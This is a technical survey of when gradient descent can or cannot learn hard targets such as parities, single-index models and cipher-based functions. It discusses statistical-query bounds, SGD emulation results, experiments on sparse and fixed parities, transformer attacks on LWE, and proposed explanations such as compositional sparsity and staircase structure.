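For any polynomial-time learning algorithm, Abbe and Sandon construct a network that emulates the algorithm when trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. Some of the weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network includes a circuit that reads the memory and the new example and computes what the algorithm would store next. The network is designed so that a gradient step writes these values into the memory weights and leaves the circuit unchanged. After training, the network uses its memory to compute predictions. The architecture and initial weights don't depend on the target or the data, so the network has to learn the target from the examples.

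SGD can learn parities by emulating Gaussian elimination, and a network of size about n² with on the order of log n layers is enough. With t examples, the construction still works if every weight is off by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, although errors of inverse-polynomial size prevent every efficient statistical-query algorithm from learning parities. The cryptographic theorems still apply, because the construction can only reproduce algorithms that run in polynomial time.

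### Precision and batch size

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, locate the boundary between these two results. In their model, SGD averages the gradient over a fresh batch of b examples, limits each entry to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. There are two regimes:

- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can emulate any algorithm that learns from examples.
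- If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ) for a certain constant C, SGD can do nothing that a statistical-query algorithm couldn't do with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8, apart from a difference of δ in the expected error.

For ρ = 1/1024, the first regime covers batches of up to 127 examples, and the second begins at about a million times C log(Tp/δ) examples. At any batch size, SGD on a suitable network can emulate statistical-query algorithms with tolerance 16ρ. It is not known what else SGD can do at batch sizes between the two regimes.

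The first condition arises because a single example can change an average over b examples by up to 1/b. If the rounding is finer than that, the learner can count exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract a complete example. Suppose b = 100 and 52 examples in the first batch have label 1. The learner picks label 1 with probability 0.52. In the next batch, it looks only at examples with the chosen label, counts how many have a 1 as their first bit, and picks that bit in the same way. After about seven choices, a batch often contains only one example that matches them all, and the learner can read that example's remaining bits from the other entries of the same gradient. The extracted example has the same distribution as an ordinary random example.

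Yang's lower bound for the honest oracle doesn't rule this out, because that oracle draws new examples for every yes-or-no query, whereas all the entries of a gradient are computed from the same batch.

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, can also emulate any algorithm that learns from m examples, if it trains on m examples with gradient precision ρ < 1/(8m). For a million examples, 23 bits of precision are enough. Abbe and colleagues point out, however, that people often train deep networks with only a few bits.

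These emulating networks are contrived, because their initial weights encode a computer and its program, which random initialization would essentially never produce. The 2021 construction also uses a special activation function with five linear pieces, whose flat middle section stops rounding errors from slowly changing the circuit. With ordinary ReLUs, the designer would have to freeze some of the weights. Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with its emulation. But their theorem does rule out any proof that SGD fails on parities for every polynomial-size network and initialization, so a proof that SGD fails on parities has to use some property of the networks people actually train.

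### One hidden direction

A more practical gap appears in single-index models, where the label depends on only one direction in the input space. The input x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, and the label is y = g(z), where z = ⟨w, x⟩ and w is an unknown unit vector. An exhaustive search can find w from a number of examples proportional to d, but the number an efficient algorithm needs depends on g.

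Two exponents describe this dependence, both defined with Hermite polynomials. The first few are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which the label correlates with the degree-k Hermite polynomial. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. The generative exponent is never larger than the information exponent, since the learner can leave the label as it is.

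Take g(z) = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, and the average of y(z² − 1) is 0 because y changes sign with z. The information exponent is therefore 3. But if the learner cubes the labels, the average of y³z is

E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The cubed labels correlate with z itself, so the generative exponent is 1.

More simply, a learner can average the inputs whose labels exceed 2. Such labels occur only when z is above 2, since z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)². In 1,000 dimensions, about 1,000 of 44,000 examples have labels above 2. The average of these inputs has a component of about 2.4 along w and a random error of length about 1, so it points roughly in the right direction. Keeping only the large labels is a transformation of the label that a correlational learner can't make.

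A correlational learner that can't make exponentially many queries needs on the order of d^(k/2) examples when the information exponent k is greater than 2. A general statistical-query learner needs on the order of d^(k\*/2) examples when the generative exponent k\* is greater than 2, and Damian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that matches this bound. Both lower bounds rely on the rule of thumb that an average over N examples has an error of about 1/√N.

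Plain SGD that uses each example once does worse than the correlational bound. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, explain why with a signal-to-noise calculation. A neuron with random weights has a component of about 1/√d along w, relative to its length. The useful part of the average gradient is proportional to this number raised to the power k − 1. The gradient from a single example has a length of about √d, and averaging N fresh examples reduces the random part to about √(d/N). The update points towards w more than a random vector would only if

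d^(−(k−1)/2) / √(d/N) > 1/√d,

which means that N must exceed d^(k−1).

The table compares three targets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Plain one-pass SGD | Correlational queries | General queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

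The second target gives the same label for z and −z, so no transformation of the label can correlate with z, and the target's generative exponent is 2. A polynomial's generative exponent is 2 if it is even and 1 otherwise. In the third case, every label below the maximum comes from one value of |z| below 1 and one above 1, in proportions that make the average of z² exactly 1. The average over all inputs is also 1, so knowing the label doesn't change the average of z². Damian and colleagues prove that smooth functions can have any generative exponent.

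### Using the same examples twice

A learner doesn't have to transform the labels explicitly. Training on the same examples more than once can do it implicitly. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one neuron that computes s(⟨v, x⟩) and starts from v = 0. Ignoring the part of the gradient that doesn't involve the label, the first step with learning rate η gives

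v = ηs′(0) · y · x.

The neuron's input on the same example is now cy, where c = ηs′(0)‖x‖². The second step on that example therefore adds

η · y · s′(cy) · x.

For example, if s′(t) = 1 + t + t², then y · s′(cy) = y + cy² + c²y³. For the target z³ − 3z, the averages of yx and y²x are both zero, but the average of y³x is 324w, so the second step moves the neuron towards w even though the loss is still the squared error.

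With a larger batch, all the other examples also affect the neuron's input on a given example in the second step. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, show that when the batch size is proportional to d, these contributions act as noise of about the same size as the example's own contribution, so the signal survives. They call this "hidden progress" because the weights have gained no component along w after the first step.

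In the paper's simulations with 5,000 dimensions, a single ReLU trained repeatedly on the same batch of 15,000 examples learned the direction of z³ − 3z in two steps. With fresh examples at every step, it learned nothing. Neither method succeeded on the even target of degree 4, and the paper proves that no fixed number of steps is enough for even targets with batches of this size. The paper's result on reusing data disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reuse could not improve on the correlational bound.

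Lee and colleagues went beyond finding the direction and proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn the whole function. For any polynomial g, the network reaches a small error with a number of examples and steps proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. This includes polynomials that are even functions, though training has to run longer for them. For a generative exponent k\* above 2, their method needs about d^(k\*−1) examples. The theorem covers a variant of SGD that trains the two layers one after the other and gives each neuron its own polynomial activation function. But reusing data also helped in an experiment with 1,024 ordinary ReLUs. When g was z³ − 3z, repeated steps on one batch reached a low test error with roughly d examples, while one-pass SGD failed to find the direction even with on the order of d² examples.

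For generative exponents of 3 or more, this left a gap between d^(k\*−1) and the statistical-query bound of d^(k\*/2). Chen, Wu and colleagues closed it, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm trains a network with one hidden layer. It transforms the labels, which can be done by reusing batches, and perturbs the weights to strengthen the signal in the gradient. For z²e^(−z²), this reduces the number of examples required from d³ to d², and in their experiments the number grew roughly like d². If w has only k nonzero entries, and k is much smaller than √d, about k^(k\*) examples suffice. With 10,000 input coordinates, 20 of them relevant, and a generative exponent of 4, that means on the order of 160,000 examples instead of 100 million.

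A network trained with gradients can match the best statistical-query algorithms on these problems, but the proof is for an algorithm designed to do so. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* finds that, even when the exponents are favourable, heavy label noise can create a large gap between the amount of data that efficient algorithms need and the amount that would suffice with unlimited computation.

 

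The same March 2026 paper attributes a similar gap to the same cause when the target is a sum of several hidden units, whose directions the learner has to tell apart.

### Limits without the statistical-query model

Statistical-query bounds can also make gradient descent look worse than it is. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives an example in which the target copies one of d input bits. SGD on a sparsely connected network with one hidden layer finds the right bit in a number of steps proportional to log d. But a learner that queries whole vectors, such as gradients, and receives answers with an error of length at most τ needs at least τ²d/2 queries, which is 5,000 for a million bits and τ = 0.1. The bound is this high because an adversary can put the whole error on the one entry that matters, whereas sampling error spreads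 over all the entries.

Barzilai and Shamir therefore analyse plain SGD directly, with one fresh example per step and no added noise. For a single neuron, the gradient at step t is a number aₜ times the input xₜ, so after T steps the weights are

v_T = v₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).

If the aₜ were fixed numbers and the inputs Gaussian, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and the component of v_T along the hidden direction would stay at about 1/√d of the length of v_T. In training, however, aₜ depends on xₜ and on all the earlier examples. The proof shows that the weights still behave much like a random walk if the average gradient is small and a few rare examples don't dominate the updates. The gradient condition number measures how much rare examples could dominate by comparing the largest possible squared gradient with the typical one.

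The first application is to the target sin(⟨u, x⟩), where u has length √d. Shamir's earlier theorem on periodic targets relied on an oracle that could add error to each gradient, which the new theorem does not require. The new theorem covers networks that sum polynomially many hidden units with standard activations such as the ReLU, starting from random Gaussian weights. For large enough d, the loss almost certainly stays exponentially close to its initial value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps, or about 10⁴³ steps when d is a million. This holds even if the hidden units compute sines, so that a single unit could represent the target.

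The second application confirms the signal-to-noise calculation for single-index models. When the information exponent k is greater than 1, plain SGD needs at least d^(k−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. A version for deeper networks and several hidden directions assumes that the first layer is much narrower than d and that the gradient condition number stays bounded. The emulating networks violate the second assumption, because the gradients of some of their neurons vanish at certain times. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether only such artificial networks violate it.

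### What remains unproved

These direct limits apply to a simplified form of training, with Gaussian inputs, a small learning rate, and a loss that rewards agreement between output and label without penalising large outputs. Most importantly, every step uses a new example. Ordinary training makes many passes over a finite data set, and the results on reused batches show that the d^(k−1) limit can then fail.

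The generative exponent is the natural candidate for a limit that still applies when gradient descent reuses examples, since no transformation of the labels can lower it. Dandi and colleagues expect the hardness results for general statistical queries to apply to gradient descent with about d examples. But nobody has proved this for repeated passes without added noise, and the statistical-query bounds can't hold for every algorithm that uses individual examples, because the LLL attack beats them on some noise-free targets.

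A similar question is whether an ordinary ReLU network can learn parities from exact labels when it starts from random weights and makes many passes over polynomially many examples. The emulation theorem shows that some networks can learn parities from exact labels. None of the theorems here rules this out for ordinary ReLU networks, so the evidence that they fail comes from experiments. If the labels are noisy and learning parity with noise is hard, no network can learn parities in a polynomial-length training run.

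## What happens when gradient descent is run on a hard target?

In experiments, ordinary networks trained by gradient descent fail to learn parities of many bits. They do learn parities of a few bits, in a number of steps not far above the statistical-query lower bounds.

### Random parities of thirty bits

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to predict the parity of a random subset of its d input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is enough to represent any such parity. After a fixed number of training steps, accuracy was lower for larger d. At around 30 input bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

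Gradient descent fails because the gradient is almost the same for every target. At any fixed setting of the weights, each of the 2ᵈ parities gives its own average gradient. The paper proves that the mean squared distance between these gradients and their common average is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For d = 30, a typical gradient differs from the average by at most about G/33,000. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of a billion random examples. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

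This argument considers one setting of the weights at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the argument does not prove that SGD cannot learn parities.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also hid a parity inside an image task. Each input was a list of k pictures, each 28 × 28 pixels and showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each picture and a second network combined the scores. When training used only the final label, learning was slow even with 20,000 steps, and for larger k it made no progress. Learning was much faster when the first network was also trained on the slope of each picture, and those runs took only 2,500 steps.

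### Parities of a few bits

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parities, which depend on only k = 2, 3 or 4 out of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, whereas a random parity of 30 bits depends on about 15. Every training step used fresh random examples. The 15 main configurations included networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLUs and single neurons with a wave-shaped activation. The experiments also varied the loss function, the distribution of initial weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024 examples.

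For every combination, at least one of four learning rates brought at least 5 of 25 runs to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

The number of steps grew like n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture. A statistical-query algorithm with a constant tolerance needs on the order of nᵏ queries, so training came fairly close to this limit. The match holds only for small n, since the exponent grew as n increased.

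It is surprising that training adapts to k at all, because nothing in these networks favours functions of few bits. One possible explanation is that SGD wanders at random until it happens to find the right bits. Barak and colleagues give two observations against this:

- A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but in a million runs training never did.
- The number of steps depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

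The networks weren't doing Gaussian elimination either, because they also made progress when some labels were wrong, in some cases reaching perfect accuracy.

### The signal in the first gradient

The first gradient already contains information about which bits matter. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label y is the product of the k relevant bits. Take a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1, and a loss that rewards agreement between its output and y. The first step changes weight i in proportion to the average of

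y · xᵢ · [x₁ + … + xₙ > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits. The bracket records whether most of the bits are +1, and for small k this majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

For a parity of two bits out of 31, the average has size 0.072 for the relevant weights and 0.0025 for the others. About a thousand examples are enough to tell them apart. For a parity of four bits, the sizes are 0.0025 and 0.0003, and it takes on the order of a million examples. For fixed k, the number of examples grows like n^(k−1), up to a logarithmic factor. (If k is odd, the neuron also needs a bias, because the majority has no correlation with parities of an even number of bits.)

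With small batches, the noise in each step is much larger than this signal. But the signal keeps pushing the relevant weights in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps t, while the effect of the noise grows only like √t. In the experiments, the relevant weights moved steadily away from the others while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. During the flat phase, the largest change in any weight since the start was enough to distinguish training on a parity from training on noise.

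Barak and colleagues prove that SGD learns k-sparse parities on n bits with a ReLU network of roughly 2ᵏ hidden units, but the proof requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ examples. It does not cover their successful runs with Gaussian starting weights or a single example per step.

### Why the loss stays flat for so long

A simplified network makes the flat phase easy to calculate. Divide the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and let the network multiply k weighted sums, one for each block. If the gradients are exact, only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights share a common value v with

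dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 4, the weights on the relevant bits reach the value v at time ½(1 − 1/v²) and become infinite at time ½. Suppose each block has 100 bits. The sum of a block's 99 irrelevant bits typically has size about 10, so at first the relevant bit rarely decides the sign of the block's sum. The error falls below 49% only when v passes 5, after 96% of the training time.

Reusing a limited set of examples can delay learning further. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLUs on far fewer than nᵏ examples, with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. For some training set sizes, the network first fitted its training data while failing on new inputs, and learned the parity only much later. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

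### Matching the statistical-query bound

Barak and colleagues' proof needs about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Each hidden unit has n weights, and each example contributes one number per weight. For fixed k, the number of units doesn't depend on n, so the total is about n^k numbers, which matches the lower bound on statistical queries.

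The method is a form of sign gradient descent. It moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction set by its gradient's sign, or not at all if the gradient is below a threshold. It also shrinks all the weights at every step. Suppose the weights start at ±1, each move is 0.1, and the shrinkage is 10%. In about half of the hidden units, the gradient pushes the relevant weights in the direction they already point, so a weight of 1 becomes 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The irrelevant weights have gradients below the threshold, so after 100 steps they have shrunk to about 0.00003. In the other units, all the weights shrink, and the resulting network computes the parity.

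The method used by Kou and colleagues takes a number of steps proportional to k log n, with about n^(k−1) examples in each batch. For sparse parities, a gradient method can therefore do about as well as the worst-case bound allows. But their activation, zᵏ, is tailored to the problem, and looking at each weight's sign separately helps only if the relevant features are individual input coordinates.

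### One fixed parity

Worst-case bounds do not show that any particular parity is hard to learn, because a learner could just output that parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a parity known in advance is not difficult to learn, since a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. But ordinary networks also fail to learn that parity.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent can fail to learn a fixed parity of s bits, even though a network of s + 1 ReLUs could compute it exactly. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and Gaussian starting weights. Training follows the exact average gradient of a loss that rewards correlation with the target, and adds Gaussian noise at every step. For any such parity, the correlation between the network's output and the target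 then stays below e^(−s/18) with high probability, unless the width, the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in s.

For example, if a network with 1,000 hidden units is trained on the parity of all bits of a 2,000-bit input, and the starting weights and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation after a million steps is almost certainly below 10⁻⁴⁸. With these settings, the theorem requires a parity of about 1,500 bits or more, so it gives only a general explanation of the failures seen with a few dozen bits.

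The proof depends on how well a parity correlates with a threshold unit. For a unit with Gaussian weights and no bias, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−s/4), so the gradient is tiny almost everywhere. One exception is a unit whose weights are all equal, which computes a majority and has a correlation of order 1/√s with the parity of all s bits. But because the gradient is tiny elsewhere, training is essentially a random walk and is extremely unlikely to reach such a point.

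This argument requires the distribution of the weights to stay nearly symmetric in all directions, so the theorem uses Gaussian noise and the correlation loss. For the squared error, Shoshani and Shamir can handle only a single ReLU. They conjecture that SGD also fails on parities for a very broad class of architectures.

### Starting weights of plus or minus one

Equal weights and weights of equal size with random signs are exceptions for the parity of all the bits. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network with one hidden layer of polynomially many ReLUs learns this parity perfectly from starting weights of ±1. With the correlation loss, one exact gradient step on the output weights is enough. The result extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits.

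Weights of ±1 help because a hidden unit's weighted sum then determines the parity of the input x (the product of its ±1 bits), up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. The sum is the number of positions where x and the weight vector w agree minus the number where they disagree. For example, if x has 50 bits and the sum is 10, then x and w agree in 30 positions and disagree in 20. Since 20 is even, the product of the bits of x equals the product of the weights. The ReLU's output keeps a correlation of order 1/√d with the parity of d bits, and the output weights can combine many such units.

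This fails with Gaussian starting weights, because the weighted sum no longer counts disagreements. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent from such weights, with the correlation loss and a little added noise, does no better than guessing in polynomially many steps for every parity that uses at least half of the bits. If the starting weights are ±1 plus Gaussian noise, the network still learns the parity of all d bits when that noise is of order 1/d, but fails when it is a large enough constant. What happens between these noise levels is an open question.

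Their experiments used deeper networks, with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLUs, trained on 50-bit inputs in batches of 64 examples. The networks learned the full parity from ±1 starting weights. Their accuracy fell as the noise in the starting weights grew. Noise that still allowed some learning on 50-bit inputs prevented it on longer ones. Training also failed if the starting weights came from {−2, −1, 1, 2}, or if zeros replaced some of the ±1 weights.

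A statistical-query bound can't capture this difference because it applies only to classes of functions. Whether gradient descent learns a particular function depends on the function, the network, and the network's starting weights.

### Training a larger network

Livni and colleagues showed experimentally that a network trains more easily if it is larger than the one that produced the labels. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) offers some theoretical support, showing that the loss surface has more favourable geometry as the network grows.

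The reason is simple in an extreme case, where there are 1,000 training examples and the last hidden layer has 1,000 units. If the weights below the output are random, the outputs of those units on the examples will generally form an invertible 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so solving a system of linear equations gives output weights that fit every label. This would work just as well if the labels were random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network will predict well on new inputs. Livni and colleagues note that networks this large will overfit in any reasonable scenario.

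Using a larger network can make training easier for some targets, but cryptographic hardness rules it out as a general solution. The theorems cover improper learners, so they still apply when the trained network is polynomially larger than the one that produced the labels.

For sparse parities, the benefit of extra width is limited. Barak and colleagues trained networks of up to three million hidden units on parities of three bits out of 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The number of training steps levelled off at large widths, whereas it would have roughly halved with each doubling of width if the units had searched independently. The main advantage of wide networks was fewer unusually slow runs.

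### Networks trained to break LWE

Learning with errors (LWE) samples are also labelled examples, with the list a as the input and the noisy weighted sum b as the label. *SALSA* (2022) describes an attack that trains a transformer to predict b from a, then extracts the secret from the trained model.

If the secret consists of 0s and 1s, even a rough predictor of b can reveal it, because adding a number K to one entry of a changes b by K, modulo q, if the corresponding secret entry is 1 and leaves b unchanged if it is 0. *SALSA* reports recovering secrets from low-accuracy transformers.

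The attack succeeded in dimensions up to 128, for secrets made of 0s and a few 1s. Such secrets are far easier to find than those in Regev's cipher, whose entries are random numbers modulo p. There are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s among 128 positions. Secrets with more 1s are harder for the attack because transformers are poor at modular arithmetic. The paper suggests that larger models might reach dimension 256, which practical systems use.

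*NoMod* (2025), which presents another attack on Module-LWE, describes two successors to SALSA. PICANTE reaches higher dimensions by first running a lattice algorithm that combines the original samples into new ones with different errors. VERDE improves this preprocessing and handles more kinds of secrets. Both attacks therefore rely partly on conventional lattice reduction, which they run before training.

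By 2026, researchers were also using AI to attack ciphers by having language models write attack programs. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 of the other 142 at full strength. Some of these attacks exploited flaws in a scheme's design or code, so breaking a scheme this way doesn't necessarily yield an algorithm for the underlying mathematical problem.

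## Why does gradient descent succeed on real data?

A hardness theorem for a class of networks means that every efficient algorithm fails on some member of the class. Gradient descent can succeed on photographs and text without contradicting any such theorem, as long as the functions behind those tasks are not among the hard ones. This doesn't explain what the functions behind real tasks have in common.

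Most proposed explanations attribute the success of training to some property of real tasks. We can test these explanations against the hard constructions. If parities or cipher-based networks also have the property, it cannot be enough to make learning tractable. If they lack it, it might be the explanation, but we would still have to check that real tasks have it.

### Properties that hard targets share

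Two common conjectures about real data are that it has a low-dimensional structure and that it has a hierarchical one (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023, *SGD learning on neural networks*). Low-dimensional structure alone does not explain why gradient descent succeeds. The label of a periodic neuron depends on a single direction in the input space, yet learning that neuron from slightly noisy labels is as hard as a lattice problem. Hard targets also exist when the inputs lie on gently bending curves and when the targets' weights contain a little random noise, and they stay hard even if the learner trains a much larger network.

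Another proposal is that the functions people care about are rare. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued, as *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts, that scientists use neural networks for only a small fraction of all possible functions, and that these functions often have symmetries and reflect local interactions. This helps to explain why a network of moderate size can represent them. However, a small set of functions can still be hard to search. There are 2^(2^100) ways to label all 100-bit inputs with 0s and 1s, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are parities, yet statistical-query algorithms cannot find the right parity. Symmetry is not enough for ordinary networks either. The parity of all the bits stays the same however one reorders them, and networks with Gaussian starting weights still fail to learn it. (A learner designed around this symmetry would only need to find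 the right answer for each possible number of 1s.)

The 2025 paper adds measured facts about data, such as Ruderman's finding that natural images are scale invariant, meaning that their statistics stay much the same when one zooms in or out. But facts about the images alone don't constrain the labels. If each photograph were labeled with a pseudorandom function of its pixels, no efficient learner could predict the labels of new photographs. In a similar experiment in 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks fitted both real and random labels almost perfectly, but predicted the labels of new images well only when trained on real ones. An explanation therefore has to address how labels depend on inputs.

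### Composition from simple parts

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, argue that successful learning depends on the target function being built from simple parts. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from polynomially many smaller functions, each of which reads at most a fixed number of values. The parity of 16 bits is an example, because a binary tree of 15 XOR gates computes it and each gate reads only two values.

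Compositional structure makes functions much easier to represent. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate a function of d variables to within ε. If the function is composed of two-input functions, a deep network with matching connections needs only about d·ε^(−2). For d = 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,600 parameters instead of 10¹⁶, ignoring constants.

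Every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. If a program runs in polynomial time, a circuit with polynomially many two-input gates can do the same computation, with the gates as the parts. This generality is useful in a theory of representation, but it means that compositional sparsity can't distinguish the functions that are easy to learn from the hard ones. The hard networks in the cryptographic theorems are all quick to evaluate, so they are compositionally sparse too. A pseudorandom function on 128-bit inputs, for instance, is a chain of 128 applications of the same small generator.

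Poggio and Fraser mostly set aside the question of how training finds good weights. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) address it in *Position*. Although they argue that deep networks succeed by exploiting compositional sparsity, they cite the hardness of pseudorandom functions and conclude that this property is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. In their view, the learner needs information from another source. Convolutional networks, for example, connect each unit to a small patch of the image, which builds part of the composition into the network. A learner with separate training data for each part of a function could also learn the parts one at a time.

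Danhofer and colleagues also list narrower classes that are easier to learn, including polynomials with few terms. A known method needs only about s²n examples to learn a polynomial with s terms on n input bits, but this bound doesn't include the time needed to process them. A parity is a polynomial with a single term, so if learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn this whole class from noisy random examples.

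### Parts that correlate with the label

To learn a composition from its final output, a learner needs some information about its parts. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, propose that this information comes from local correlation, a correlation between the label and simple patterns in the input.

In one experiment, networks with 128 hidden ReLUs were trained on the parity of five bits out of 128. Training failed completely when every bit was equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the network reached perfect accuracy when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6.

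Each biased bit has an average of 0.2. The label times a relevant bit is the product of the other four relevant bits, so its average is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. For an irrelevant bit, the product has six factors, so the average is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. With fair bits, both averages are 0. Detecting a correlation of 0.0016 takes on the order of 400,000 examples, which is feasible. For a parity of 50 bits, however, the correlation would be below 10⁻³⁴, which is why the positive theorem for parities covers only about log n bits.

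Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove a more general result for targets that are trees of two-input gates. If the output of every gate that matters correlates with the label clearly better than a constant guess does, layer-by-layer gradient descent learns the target in polynomial time. Without such correlations, gradient-based methods fail. The positive result requires the trained network to have the same tree structure as the target, so the wiring is fixed in advance and only the gates have to be learned.

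Local correlation could explain why gradient descent succeeds on real data, because the cryptographic targets lack it. If a simple feature of a ciphertext correlated noticeably with the encrypted bit, an attacker could use the feature to guess the bit. Abbe and Sandon believe images and sounds are different. They expect a network with random starting weights to compute something slightly correlated with a typical image label, and they expect small changes to the weights to strengthen that correlation, which would give training a place to start. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it.

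One correlated feature is not enough for high accuracy. The earlier example was a function that is true when the first bit is 1 and otherwise equals a parity of the remaining bits. Finding the first bit does not help the network learn the parity. For training to continue, each part the network learns has to make the next one easier to find.

### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, describe targets with exactly this feature. The inputs are d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. Compare two targets,

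y = x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the learner doesn't know which three inputs matter.

For the second target, the average of y·xᵢ is 1 for i = 1 and 0 for every other input, so checking each input once reveals x₁. Subtracting x₁ from the label leaves x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. If the learner multiplies this remainder by x₁xᵢ, the average is

E[(x₂ + x₂x₃)xᵢ],

which is 1 for i = 2 and 0 for the other remaining inputs. Subtracting x₁x₂ as well leaves x₁x₂x₃, and multiplying by x₁x₂ exposes x₃. With 100 inputs, the learner needs at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 averages.

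For the first target, the average of y times any single input or any product of two inputs is 0. A learner that uses such averages has to search all 161,700 products of three inputs.

Gradient descent has a similar effect to these subtractions, though it doesn't carry them out explicitly. Once the weights on x₁ have grown, the gradient for the weights on x₂ becomes much larger.

Any function of bits is a weighted sum of products like these. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input to those already used. The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ have the property, but x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ do not.

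Abbe and colleagues studied very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on fresh examples at every step. In this setting, a target must have the merged-staircase property to be learnable from a number of examples proportional to d. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients, although training fails on some unusually symmetric targets that have it. Any method that only fits weights to a fixed list of features needs on the order of d³ examples for both x₁x₂x₃ and the three-term staircase, so the staircase helps only learners that can build new features from old ones.

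### Larger leaps

The 2023 paper extends the idea to targets with missing steps. The leap complexity of a function is the smallest number L such that its products can be ordered so that each adds at most L new inputs. The staircase above has leap 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for a target that depends on a fixed number of inputs, SGD on fresh examples takes about d steps if L is 1 and about d^(L−1) steps if L is at least 2.

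Their experiment used 100 input bits, 300 hidden units and the target

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄.

The four products add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The error dropped as the network learned each product and stayed flat for long stretches in between. According to the conjecture, learning the last product takes about 100⁴, or 10⁸, steps, while learning the parity of 14 bits without the earlier products would take about 100¹³, or 10²⁶.

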